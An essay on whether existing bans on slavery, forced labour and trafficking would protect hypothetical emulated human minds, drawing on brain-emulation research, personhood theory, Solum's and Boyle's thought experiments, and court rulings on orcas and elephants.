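# Would existing bans on slavery and forced labour protect emulated persons?

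## What emulated persons are and what the slavery bans say

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for running a human mind as software. Technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to capture how its cells connect and behave, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it thinks and acts as that person would. The resulting software is an *emulation*. Calling it an *emulated person* assumes, for the sake of argument, that it has a mind. Nobody has made a human emulation or is close to doing so.

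Under existing law, software is property, so its holder may sell it, put it to work and erase it. No one may do these things to a person. Whether the bans on slavery, forced labour and trafficking would protect an emulation depends on whom they cover, whether running a program can amount to owning or coercing somebody, and whether remedies designed for workers with bodies would help workers without them. *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (Muzyka, 2014) raised the subject of personhood rights for emulated humans. No court has ruled on an emulation since, so every answer is an inference from legal texts and precedents about other things.

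### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes brain emulation in stages. Researchers first record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, because they cannot tell from the wiring alone how strongly or how fast the cells respond. After death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. AI traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its errors. This process destroys the brain but produces a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. The researchers then model each neuron as a set of equations. The connectome determines which equations feed into which, and the recordings help set the remaining numbers. A computer runs the model forward in time, with a robotic or simulated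 body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces the causes at work inside the brain as well as the behaviour. They call a model that matches only the behaviour a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. The distinction would matter in court because a firm accused of keeping slaves would have a strong incentive to describe its product as a simulation.

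The work has gone furthest in the fruit fly. On 3 September 2026 an international consortium published the wiring map, or connectome, of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) calls it the largest whole-brain connectome to date. It is also the first in which a fly's brain and nerve cord (roughly, its spinal cord) remain joined through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eye to the leg. The reconstruction took 44 person-years of work, even with AI helping to trace the cells. *A connectomics milestone*, the announcement by Google Research, one of the partners, mentions continuing work on fish and mice.

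A map of a brain produces behaviour only when someone runs it as a simulation. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (March 2026), from the company Eon Systems, describes a simulated fly that made its way to food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and ate. The engineers joined an existing model of a fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory input to the brain and commands to the body.

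The company acknowledges that its fly model uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a real fly's brain. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each of that handful should steer the body, and a separate controller, trained to imitate flies, produces the walking. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, so it is far from emulating a person who could do skilled work.

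Lifelike movement is also weaker evidence of an accurate emulation than it looks. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a legless roundworm to the simulated body of a fly, and trained a neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked much like a fly. The team called the result biologically meaningless. They built it to show that a model can get the behaviour right with the wrong brain. A judge therefore could not tell whether a program was an emulated person just by watching what it did.

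Hobbyists have been less careful. After the September map came out, they posted videos of "fly brains" playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the projects with available source code and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Mineault found that most of these projects did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that the Beat Saber fly had overlearned a single track and barely used its visual input. Mineault adds that a connectome records how many connections run between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength and delay, along with much else that a simulation needs.

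Mammals are much further off. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was about the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. Images of a whole human brain at that resolution would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on fish larvae. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

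Recording brain activity lags behind mapping the brain's wiring. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, even in the worm. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Large clusters have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain, though with simplified neurons and wiring not measured in a human. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, in which six MIT brain researchers discuss the prospect, still calls whole brain emulation hypothetical.

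### What an owner could do

If the obstacles were overcome, a person's mind would exist as a file, and whoever held the file would have powers that no slaveholder ever had. Here, *owner* means whoever holds the file, whether or not any law would recognise the ownership. The *host* operates the computers that run the emulation, and might be a separate cloud company.

The owner could copy the file to turn one skilled worker into a thousand, each with the same memories up to the moment of copying and its own experiences afterwards. The owner could also pause a copy at any point, for any length of time, and the copy would notice nothing until it started again. Resetting a copy every evening to its state that morning would provide a worker who was always rested and never remembered the previous day's grievances. Given fast enough hardware, the owner could also speed the copies up. At ten times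 the normal rate, a thousand copies would together live through more than 27 years in one calendar day.

Editing is the most speculative power because it would require an understanding of the brain that copying does not. An owner with that understanding could remove a worker's boredom or wish to leave, whereas a slaveholder had only punishment and persuasion. Deletion seems closer to what slaveholders did, since they killed people too, but an owner who deletes a copy still has the file and can start another.

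The television comedy *Upload* is set in a world like this, and the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin analysed it in 2021 in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*. In the series, a company stores the minds of the dead and edits, slows, freezes or deletes them depending on who is paying. The uploaded minds may not work for money or make contracts, yet the company owns whatever they create. Marinotti and Lubin argue that fear of deletion could force such minds into endless intellectual labour, with no legal recourse because they are not legal persons. The minds are not the company's customers either, since a living relative or partner holds the account and can cancel it.

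A plainer case is better for testing the law. A firm scans the brain of an accountant (the *original*), keeps the file, starts 1,000 copies, and has them prepare accounts for its clients without pay. It pauses them when business is slack and deletes copies whenever it likes, including any that refuse to work. Each copy starts up remembering the original's life as its own. Under present scanning methods, the original would be dead before the first copy started, though a gentler method might leave her alive. The *stored file*, meaning the saved state of a copy that is not running, presumably experiences nothing.

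### What the bans say

Seven legal instruments bear most directly on the accountant's copies.

| Instrument | Date | Whom it binds | Its word for the protected being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution | 1865 | Government and private parties, anywhere under US jurisdiction | None; it bans the condition itself |
| Slavery Convention | 1926 | States that have joined it | "person" |
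| International Labour Organization (ILO) Convention 29, on forced labour | 1930 | States that have ratified it | "any person" |
| US Fair Labor Standards Act | 1938 | Employers within its coverage | "individual" |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 4 | 1950 | Member states of the Council of Europe | "no one" |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 8 | 1966 | States that have joined it | "no one" |
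| Palermo Protocol, on trafficking in persons | 2000 | States that have joined it, which must make trafficking a crime | "persons" |

These instruments overlap but prohibit different things. The Slavery Convention defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership. Whether control over a running program fits that definition needs a longer discussion. The ILO convention defines forced labour as work that someone exacts from a person under the menace of a penalty and for which the person has not volunteered. It applies even if nobody claims to own the worker. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude as well as slavery. In US law, involuntary servitude covers work compelled by force, legal coercion, or threats of either. The Palermo Protocol targets recruiting, moving, harbouring or receiving people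 by improper means, such as deception or coercion, in order to exploit them.

The Fair Labor Standards Act is a wage law and does not address slavery. The table includes it because it sets a minimum wage and defines "employ" to include "to suffer or permit to work." That definition is broad enough to cover employers who never signed a contract with their workers, and the firm never signed one with its copies.

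The third column matters because the firm is a private business. Five of the seven instruments are treaties, which bind governments and require them to pass and enforce laws against private abusers. A copy could not simply sue the firm under the Slavery Convention. Unlike most guarantees in the US Constitution, the Thirteenth Amendment applies directly to private conduct. But American prosecutors bring charges under the criminal statutes that Congress passed to enforce it, and those statutes do use the word "person".

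None of the seven defines the word in the last column, by species or in any other way. Their drafters had only human beings in mind and had no reason to say so. The Thirteenth Amendment leaves the most room for argument because it declares that slavery shall not exist and mentions an affected party only in its exception for convicted criminals.

### Natural persons, companies and slaves

How most of the texts apply depends on what "person" means. Lawyers use *legal person* for anything the law treats as a holder of rights or duties. Legal persons are either *natural persons*, who have so far always been human beings, or *juridical persons*, such as companies and municipalities, which the law creates.

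Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, call the two kinds of legal person non-fictional and fictional, where "fictional" means made rather than imaginary. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can dissolve them. It only recognises non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whose basic rights rest on facts about what they are. Alexander and colleagues insist that nothing belongs to both categories, and that cases which seem to straddle them usually fall into one on close inspection. For example, several countries have given legal personhood to rivers. Alexander and colleagues argue that the person in such a case is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and that the river is still an object.

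What makes something a legal person is disputed, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) sets out the two leading theories. On the orthodox theory, which most lawyers accept, a person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. If a legislature gave each copy of the accountant the right to an hour's notice before deletion, the copies would become legal persons, but they would still be working unpaid for a firm that could delete them.

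The legal philosopher Visa Kurki developed a rival, the bundle theory, in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019). It treats personhood as a cluster of incidents: owning property, suing, making contracts, answering for crimes, and having the law protect one's life and liberty. An entity can have some of these without the rest. Kurki argues, in part, that the orthodox theory gives the wrong answers. On many modern accounts of rights, an animal protected by cruelty laws holds a right, and so did an enslaved man whom the law forbade his master to murder, yet lawyers classed both as things. The bundle theory handles such mixed cases better. The American slave states, for example, tried and hanged enslaved people for crimes while denying them the power to sue, own property or marry.

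The choice between the theories changes what the copies would have to prove. Under the orthodox theory, proving that a copy is a person is easy once it has any right, but settles very little. Under the bundle theory, freedom from ownership is most naturally one of the incidents in the bundle. Nobody could then prove that a copy is a person before showing that no one may own it, because freedom from ownership would be part of what being a person means.

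Legislatures don't have to follow either theory. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed nonpersonhood statutes, which deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence and nonhuman animals, among other things, but don't change the legal status of companies. Liebman concludes from this that personhood has no stable legal meaning and that politics determines its boundaries.

Companies are a poor precedent for protecting emulations against slavery. They show that the law can recognise something that is not human as a person, but a company is a person that other people own. Shareholders can buy and sell it, take its profits, merge it with another company or wind it up, and no court treats a wholly owned subsidiary as a slave.

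Suppose the firm registered a separate company for each of its 1,000 copies. The company attached to copy 412 could open a bank account, sign contracts and sue. But the firm would hold all the shares, appoint the directors and collect the dividends, and copy 412 would go on preparing accounts under threat of deletion. If the reasoning that Alexander and colleagues apply to rivers is right, the company, not the copy, would be the legal person, and the copy would remain an object used by the company or the firm behind it.

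The wording of the bans supports the same conclusion. If "person" in the 1926 definition included juridical persons, every parent company would be a slaveholder, so the word must mean a natural person. The Fair Labor Standards Act defines "person" to include corporations, but it defines the "employee" whose wages it protects as an "individual".

The copies would therefore need recognition as natural persons. Alexander and colleagues call this recognition *legal identity*, a United Nations term, and write that under international law and the laws of most states it automatically brings freedom from slavery, the right to life and due process. The UN's working definition fits emulations badly, because legal identity starts with the registration of a birth and ends with a death certificate. The copies were never born, and the original person's legal identity may have ended on the day of the scan.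 But the definition also allows a recognised authority to confer a legal identity on someone whose birth nobody registered, so a willing government could give the copies one.

But the slavery bans also cover stateless people and people no state has registered, so the protection cannot come from identity papers. A certificate is only evidence that its holder is already a natural person. A copy would have to show that it is a natural person without being a human organism, and no legal system has yet accepted such a person.

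## The view that the bans already cover emulated persons

On one view, emulated persons need no new law to free them, because the existing bans already protect anyone with the right kind of mind, whatever that mind runs on. The writers who supply arguments for this view were mostly discussing artificial intelligence (AI), and few of them would expect those arguments to win in court today. The arguments suit emulations better than the AI they were written about, because an emulation begins as a copy of a person the law protected.

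### The wording of the Thirteenth Amendment

The Thirteenth Amendment provides that "neither slavery nor involuntary servitude" shall "exist within the United States, or any place subject to their jurisdiction", except as a punishment for crime. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified three years later, grants citizenship to "all persons born or naturalized in the United States". A copy was never born, so it would have trouble qualifying for citizenship under that wording, but the Thirteenth Amendment has no such requirement.

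The Heritage Foundation's *The Thirteenth Amendment* recounts that Thomas Jefferson wrote the amendment's impersonal wording in 1784 for the western territories, and that Congress used it in the Northwest Ordinance three years later. When Congress debated the amendment in 1864, Senator Jacob Howard defended the old wording because the public and the courts understood it perfectly well. So nobody chose the wording to leave the protected class open, though nobody narrowed that class either.

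The amendment's effect in 1865 is a stronger argument for this view than its grammar. Southern law classed enslaved people as property, and in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) the Supreme Court had held that Black Americans could not be citizens. If claimants had first needed to show that state law did not class them as property, the amendment would have freed almost nobody. The firm that runs the accountant's 1,000 copies therefore cannot win merely by showing that software is property. Its lawyers could answer that no constitutional text has ever called a program a person, whereas the original Constitution called enslaved people "persons" in the clause that counted three-fifths of them towards representation in Congress.

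The amendment also helps the copies because it binds private owners directly. In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883) the Supreme Court described it as self-executing, meaning that it needs no further legislation, and as a ban on slavery itself as well as on state laws that uphold it. So if the amendment covers the copies, the firm's title to them was void from the moment they started running, and a judge could declare this without waiting for Congress. The Heritage Foundation notes that eight justices in the same case refused to let Congress use the amendment against racial discrimination in places of public accommodation. In the 1960s and 1970s, however, the Court let Congress use it against private discrimination in contracts and property sales.

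Federal officials have already applied the principle to intellectual property, which is the kind of right a firm would probably claim over an emulation. *Endowed by Their Creator* (Boyle 2011) quotes a 1987 notice in which the US Patent and Trademark Office refused to grant patents that would cover a human being, reasoning that the Constitution prohibits even a limited property right in one. The notice supports the case for protecting emulations by treating a patent as a form of ownership that the Constitution can forbid, but it also weakens that case because it protects "a human being", the words on which the rival view of the bans relies.

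### An artificial plaintiff

The fullest treatment of such a lawsuit is *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), by the law professor Lawrence Solum. He imagines an AI that claims nobody can own it under the Thirteenth Amendment and sues its owner through a lawyer. Solum sets aside reasons of human convenience, such as the chance that unowned machines would be more productive. He asks whether the AI should win for its own sake, and works through the objections.

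One objection is that the AI is not human. Some people argue that our idea of a person comes from human lives, so a nonhuman person makes no sense. Solum replies that the idea could change once people deal every day with machines that talk and reason. Others argue that humans should keep these rights to themselves out of self-interest. Solum compares this to slave owners denying rights to anyone who was not white. But if somebody believes that being human is itself the deepest reason for protecting people, Solum writes, "I do not know how to answer."

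A second group of objections holds that some quality makes a being a person, that no machine can have it, and that a machine that seems to have it is only simulating it. If the quality is a soul, Solum thinks the objection should fail in court, whatever its merits in theology, because judges in a society of many faiths must give reasons that people of any faith could accept.

Solum takes consciousness more seriously. A being that cannot experience its own life as good or bad has no use for a right to freedom, and since only brains have produced consciousness so far, he accepts a presumption that an AI is not conscious. He then imagines a trial in which the AI testifies that it is conscious. The owner's lawyer calls it a zombie, meaning something that acts conscious but isn't, and the AI's lawyer replies that no one can directly observe another person's consciousness either. Solum thinks the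 verdict could go either way, and that the jurors' experience of similar machines outside the courtroom would sway them.

He handles the other supposed gaps in much the same way:

- **Understanding.** Some philosophers hold that a program's words mean nothing to the program. Solum expects judges and juries to lose patience with this if treating the machine as a thinking thing is what works in daily life.
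- **Feelings.** Human emotion may depend on hormones and other body chemistry that a computer lacks. He leaves this to future research, and doubts in any case that a person must have emotions.
- **Interests.** Perhaps a machine has no good of its own. People disagree so deeply about what a good life is that he thinks no court could adopt one account of it as the test.
- **Free will.** Human choices have physical causes too, so the free ones must be those that come from conscious deliberation, and a machine could deliberate.

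In discussing free will, Solum imagines a controller with a button marked "Obey" that could be fitted to a machine. He argues that the controller would deprive any machine fitted with it of an important capacity, but that its existence would not prove that other machines lacked free will, just as a similar brain implant would not prove that humans lack it. An owner who could edit copies of an emulated person would have something close to that button.

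Solum also considers the general objection that a simulation is never the real thing, just as nobody can surf on a simulated wave. He replies that a simulated mind can do the original's job, for instance by managing a trust. But he concedes that behaviour can mislead, and that scientists might one day show a particular machine to be a clever fake. His standard of proof is therefore that there would be "very good reason" to treat a machine as a person if it behaved the right way and the processes behind its behaviour were relatively similar to those of a human mind.

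Most AI could at best meet the first part. An emulation, by definition, reproduces the workings of a brain, so it would meet both parts if the model included everything that matters. An emulation that left out hormones, as today's simulated flies largely do, would still face the objection about feelings.

The last objection is that whoever makes a thing owns it. Solum traces this to John Locke, who held that people own the products of their labour. This rule would make children the property of their parents, and Locke avoided that conclusion only by saying that God makes children. Solum answers the objection without appealing to God. He supposes that scientists synthesise human DNA from raw materials and build an exact duplicate of a person. Surely, he writes, the duplicate would not be a slave. Who made an AI therefore does not settle whether it can be owned, because a court that finds the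 AI to be a person has thereby found that it is not property.

The duplicate is very nearly an emulation, except that it is made of flesh rather than software. The firm also has a weaker claim to have made the accountant's mind than an AI developer would have to have made an AI's. The firm made a scan and a model of a mind that had taken decades to form, mostly through her own work.

Still, Solum does not say that the amendment already protects his plaintiff. He asks whether an AI *ought* to have the right, thinks nobody can answer until such machines are part of ordinary life, and hopes that judges will avoid grand theory in the meantime. Boyle invented Hal, an AI that petitions a court under the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments to stop its creators from wiping it and restarting it from a backup. Several of the jurists who heard a draft wanted to limit constitutional personhood to living,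 breathing human beings born of a man and a woman. They hesitated when someone pointed out that this would exclude human clones, but Hal's case did not sway them. An emulation is connected to a human being, as a clone is, but lacks a body, as Hal does, so it is hard to guess what they would have decided about one.

### A test of capacity

*Legal Personhood for Digital Minds* (2025), a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong, proposes a test meant to let a judge decide the question. The test, set out in *Legal Personhood—Three Prong Bundle Theory*, builds on the bundle theory of personhood. An entity that claims a right must be able to understand and exercise it, and to understand and keep to the duties that come with it. A court must also be able to impose consequences on the entity if it fails in those duties.

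For the Thirteenth Amendment, the first part of the test requires the claimant to understand what giving up its labour means and to be able to make an informed and voluntary choice to do so. The series takes the matching duty from the amendment's exception for convicted criminals, so the claimant must also be able to understand and obey a sentence of forced work. Finally, a court must be able to make the claimant serve that sentence. An orca fails this test, which is consistent with the one American ruling on whether the amendment protects orcas. The series says a digital mind might pass on at least one reasonable reading of the precedents.

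The accountant's copies would easily pass the first two parts. Each remembers holding a job, negotiating a salary and perhaps resigning, and each knows what a criminal sentence is. The third part is harder, because a court that sentenced copy 412 would need to know which running program was copy 412, and would need the host to keep that program running and release no substitute. Tagging every copy with a unique identifier would help, but the owner and the host decide whether to do that. The test would therefore let a firm keep its workers outside the amendment by making them impossible to tell apart, and a test for slavery should not give the alleged slaveholder that control.

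A deeper fault in the test is that infants fail all three parts, yet nobody may own a baby. A newborn does not know what labour is, cannot obey a sentence and will not face one. Solum points out that infants and people with severe mental illness keep some constitutional rights without the usual legal liabilities. Boyle makes the same point about people in comas, arguing that human beings do not have to pass any test to count as persons.

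A defender of the series could reply that its test applies only to new kinds of entity and that humans qualify automatically. But then humans qualify because of their species, and someone has to explain why a copy must pass a test that a baby doesn't have to. Solum saw this difficulty too, and acknowledged in a footnote that we may protect infants only because they are human.

The test also seems to rest on a misreading of the amendment's exception. The exception lets the state impose forced work as a punishment, but it does not make being punishable a condition of being free. The test is more useful for including claimants than for excluding them, because a copy that passes all three parts has shown that it can do everything a free adult worker can do, while failing them would prove little.

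### Treating persons as objects

Alexander and colleagues start instead from the requirement that the law should not contradict itself, which legal theorists of rival schools accept. They expect that treating very humanlike AI systems as objects will force courts into contradictions, and they cite slavery as the precedent. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems have minds or deserve anything.

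Roman law classed slaves both as human beings with their own wills and as property. Once masters began using slaves to run businesses, it became awkward that nobody could sue a slave. American law was similarly inconsistent about whether to count enslaved people as part of a state's population, and about the status of those who had lived in free states. *Dred Scott* denied citizenship even to free Black Americans, many of whom had been voting for years. Alexander and colleagues argue that these contradictions weakened both legal systems, and that the American ones contributed to the Civil War.

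The accountant's copies would raise the same problem. Suppose copy 412 knowingly signs off false accounts without any manager knowing. If the copy is equipment, nobody at the firm intended to deceive anyone, and a charge of fraud may fail. If a court attributes the copy's knowledge to the firm, as it would an employee's, the copy is treated as a worker in deciding whether the firm is liable for a client's losses, even though it is still denied wages because it is classed as a machine.

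Alexander and colleagues conclude that the law should eventually recognise some advanced systems as natural persons. They argue that a manufactured system can be a natural person because "natural" here means "not created by legal convention". They reject using companies as stand-ins for the systems, pointing out that the remedy for slavery was to free the slaves themselves. They also report a near consensus that a being is a person if it is sentient and can act on moral reasons. An emulated person meets both conditions if it has the mind that the term assumes.

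A legislature could also make the law coherent by declaring every emulation an object and rewriting the law of fraud to match, though the result might be harsh. Alexander and colleagues themselves cite earlier scholars who appealed to coherence in arguing against personhood for any AI. They call their own conclusion tentative, would leave the criteria to legislatures and courts, and think that AI systems as of 2025 should remain objects. The coherence argument supports changing the law. Under existing law, it helps an emulation only where a judge faces a text that could be read either way, as the Thirteenth Amendment arguably could.

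### The claim to be the same person

So far the copy has argued that the law should protect someone new. An emulation can also make an argument that no other software could. Copy 412 could tell the court that it *is* the accountant, and ask when and by what procedure she lost her freedom. She was free when she went in for the scan, and she would have stayed free with an artificial heart, and presumably with an implant in place of a damaged part of her brain. On this argument, the copy is the same woman after a more complete replacement, and the firm must explain why the last step made her property.

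If the original has died, the first obstacle is her death certificate. Courts sometimes annul a finding of death when a missing person turns up alive, but that person still has the same body. Most American states define death as the irreversible end of either breathing and circulation or all functions of the entire brain. The copy could argue that her brain's functions have not ended, because a computer is now performing them. A judge would more likely take "brain" to mean the biological organ, which technicians have cut into slices. Her heirs would argue for that reading to keep the house they inherited from her.

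If the firm had scanned her while she was alive, then to show that the copy is not her, it would have to insist that she was dead, and so admit that its scan had killed her. A firm that waited until she had died of another cause would avoid this problem.

If the original survives the scan, the strict claim that the copy is the same legal person fails. She still has her house, her marriage and her vote, and the copy cannot be the same legal person without a share in all three. The copy can still make the weaker claim that, because both have the same past, the law has to give a reason for leaving one free and letting a company own the other. The obvious reason is that only the original has a human body, which brings back the objection that Solum could not answer.

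The strict claim becomes unworkable when there are 1,000 copies of the accountant. Alexander and colleagues ask which instance of a copied AI system would hold its legal personhood, and treat the difficulty of answering as a reason against personhood for current systems. A court could rule that the first copy to run is the accountant, but the firm could then release that copy and keep the other 999. If the court instead treated all the copies as one person, a conviction of one copy would apply to all of them.

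The puzzle arises mainly over things that people cannot share. Only one claimant can be sole owner of the house, and the accountant gets only one vote in an election. But every copy can be free from slavery, because freeing one takes nothing from the others. The sensible solution is to give each copy a new legal identity from the moment it starts, much as the law treats identical twins as two people. The copies could then no longer claim to be the accountant or to own her house.

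Continuity with the original person would still be evidence of what kind of mind an emulation has. A judge faced with an unfamiliar AI has to work out what sort of mind it has, if any. If an emulation is accurate, each copy has the mind of somebody whose right to freedom nobody doubted.

The firm would surely produce a contract in which the accountant signed away all rights in her copies, but the contract fails by the same reasoning. If a copy is the same person as the accountant, she agreed to her own enslavement, and American courts do not enforce such agreements. If it is a different person, it is not bound by a contract it never signed.

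### Recognition before the law

Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and Article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both give everyone the right to "recognition everywhere as a person before the law". The Declaration is not a binding treaty, but the Covenant is, and states may not suspend Article 16 even in an emergency. The right rules out practices such as civil death, an old punishment that stripped living convicts of their legal existence. If emulated persons count as part of "everyone", a state bound by the Covenant could not lawfully apply a statute declaring that they are not persons. They would have trouble enforcing this right in the United States, because the government ratified the Covenant on the understanding that its main articles need legislation before courts can apply them.

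The dispute is over whether "everyone" includes the copies. The Declaration opens by stating that all human beings are born free and equal, which does not help the copies, since they are arguably not human and were not born. Alexander and colleagues suggest two ways around such wording. A court might find that the drafters wrote "human" without meaning to exclude anyone else, as some judges have held about "man" in older texts. Or it might treat the treaty as a living instrument and read it to suit present needs. Alexander and colleagues also ask how lawyers would want to read these texts if humanlike extraterrestrials arrived and sought to join our societies.

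The accountant's copies have a better claim than the extraterrestrials. Every state had to recognise the accountant as a person before the law, and Article 16 does not let a state withdraw that recognition from someone who is still alive. A copy that could persuade a court that the accountant had survived the scan would not need to argue about what "everyone" means.

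## The view that the bans protect only human beings

A judge ruling on the accountant's copies today would probably start from the simpler reading that the bans protect only human beings and that a program is not one. American courts have rejected claims to freedom on behalf of orcas, elephants and chimpanzees, and a federal appeals court has refused to accept software as an inventor. Some of those courts' reasons would also defeat the copies' claims, but others depend on facts about animals that are not true of the copies.

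### The orca case

In *Tilikum et al v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc. et al* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California had to decide whether the Thirteenth Amendment protects orcas. The animal rights group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and five individuals had sued on behalf of Tilikum and four other wild-caught orcas at SeaWorld's parks in Florida and California. They asked the court to declare that SeaWorld was holding the orcas in slavery and involuntary servitude, and to order a remedy. According to their complaint, SeaWorld had cut the orcas off from their families, given them no means of escape, subjected them to its will and bred them by artificial insemination. Much of this would also fit the accountant's copies, with copying in place of breeding.

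Judge Jeffrey Miller dismissed the suit without a trial. A federal court can hear a case only if a ruling could remedy the plaintiff's injury, and the judge held that no ruling under this amendment could help an orca, because the amendment covers only humans.

The judge relied first on the text of the Thirteenth Amendment. An 1864 edition of Webster's dictionary defined slavery as the "entire subjection of one person to the will of another", and the Supreme Court had remarked in 1873 that the word "involuntary" can apply only to human beings. The second ground was history. The Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 freed "all persons held as slaves", and the Supreme Court later called the amendment a declaration of the freedom of "all the human race". The third ground was the amendment's exception for convicted criminals. The judge reasoned that because only persons can be convicted of crimes,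 the amendment must be about persons.

Two of these grounds are weaker against an emulation than against an orca. The dictionary requires the slave to be a person, but not a human one. The same is true of the punishment clause, and being open to conviction doesn't show that a party is human, since courts regularly convict companies. The judge wrote "human beings, or persons" as though the two terms were interchangeable. This made no difference for an orca, which the judge considered neither, but the dispute over a copy of the accountant is about whether a person must be human. PETA's lawyers, Kerr, Bernstein and colleagues (2013), complained afterwards that the court had failed to address who "counts" as a legal person.

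PETA also argued that constitutional rights expand over time, and cited the rulings against school segregation and sex discrimination. The judge replied that those cases interpreted open-ended phrases such as "equal protection", whereas the Thirteenth Amendment has a single target with a settled meaning. This is harder for the copies to answer. Their best reply is that a settled meaning can apply to new things, and that even in 1865 "person" did not simply mean "member of our species". John Locke had defined a person in 1694 as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself as itself. But Locke was proposing a philosophical definition, and a judge looking for the word's ordinary meaning in 1865 might not give his definition much weight.

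A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, so another judge could decide the copies' case differently. The Supreme Court's 1873 remark carries more authority.

### What "involuntary" was meant to rule out

The remark comes from the *Slaughter-House Cases*. Louisiana had given one company a monopoly on slaughterhouses around New Orleans, and the city's butchers argued, among other things, that having to use the company's premises was a form of involuntary servitude. The argument had some basis in property law, where a "servitude" is a burden on one piece of land for somebody else's benefit, such as a right of way. Justice Samuel Miller replied that the amendment concerned personal servitude, and that the word "involuntary" proved this because it "can only apply to human beings."

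So the Court was contrasting people with land, which has no will, rather than comparing human minds with other minds. The outcome for the butchers did not depend on any comparison between minds, so lawyers would call the remark *dictum*, which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow. The same opinion said that the amendment would also protect Mexican and Chinese labourers, so the justices did not think it protected only the Black Americans its drafters mainly had in mind.

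If the remark means that only a being with a will can be unwilling, it puts emulated persons among those the bans protect. If a copy refuses to prepare another set of accounts and then prepares them only because the firm threatens to delete it, it is working involuntarily in the ordinary sense.

This reading is a problem for the copies' lawyers, because animals also have preferences about what happens to them, so an orca can be unwilling too. A judge who wanted to protect the copies without overturning the orca ruling would need a further reason. The obvious one is that a copy has a *human* will, with the accountant's memories, language and plans. On that view "human being" describes a kind of mind, while the rival reading takes it to describe a kind of organism. The 1873 opinion gives no basis for choosing between these readings, because in 1873 human minds and human organisms always went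 together.

### Elephants and chimpanzees

In most later cases, animal advocates have relied on habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court makes a captor justify holding someone. The leading decision is the New York Court of Appeals' 2022 ruling in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted the Bronx Zoo to send Happy, an elephant it had kept for some 45 years, to a sanctuary. It submitted expert evidence that elephants are self-aware, remember for decades, solve problems and feel empathy. The court accepted nearly all of this evidence but ruled against Happy by five votes to two.

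Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", so a captive's intelligence or autonomy does not affect whether the writ is available. If other courts adopt that principle for slavery, the copies' strongest evidence, that they think exactly as the accountant did, will be irrelevant.

The majority's other reasons apply less well to the copies. It observed that legal personhood usually goes with an ability to bear duties, which animals lack both individually and as a group. The copies would have that ability. The majority also warned that a ruling for Happy would throw farming, medical research and pet ownership into doubt. A ruling for emulations would not affect those practices, though it would disrupt the business of owning emulations, as abolition disrupted slaveholding.

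The majority also objected that Happy's petition was only for a move from one enclosure to another, because habeas corpus in New York generally requires immediate release. A copy might face the same objection, since it can't walk out of the building and would stop running once it left the firm's computers unless another host took it in. But a copy could choose its host and change its mind later, whereas other people would have to choose for Happy.

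The two dissenters objected that courts had used habeas corpus to free slaves while the law still classed them as property. Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent opened with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo displayed in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson agreed that Happy, unlike Benga, was not human. He argued that a court should ask whether a captivity is unjust, even if no statute forbids it, rather than whether the captive is a "person".

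The Colorado Supreme Court reached the same result on narrower grounds in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025). Six justices unanimously rejected a petition on behalf of five elephants because the state's habeas statute is available to "any person". They quoted the state's general definition of "person", which lists individuals, corporations and any "other legal entity", then consulted dictionaries and concluded that the word meant a human being in this statute. They added that the legislature would have said so explicitly if it had intended a change as large as letting animals sue. They also wrote that protection depends on being a person, not on passing a test of autonomy.

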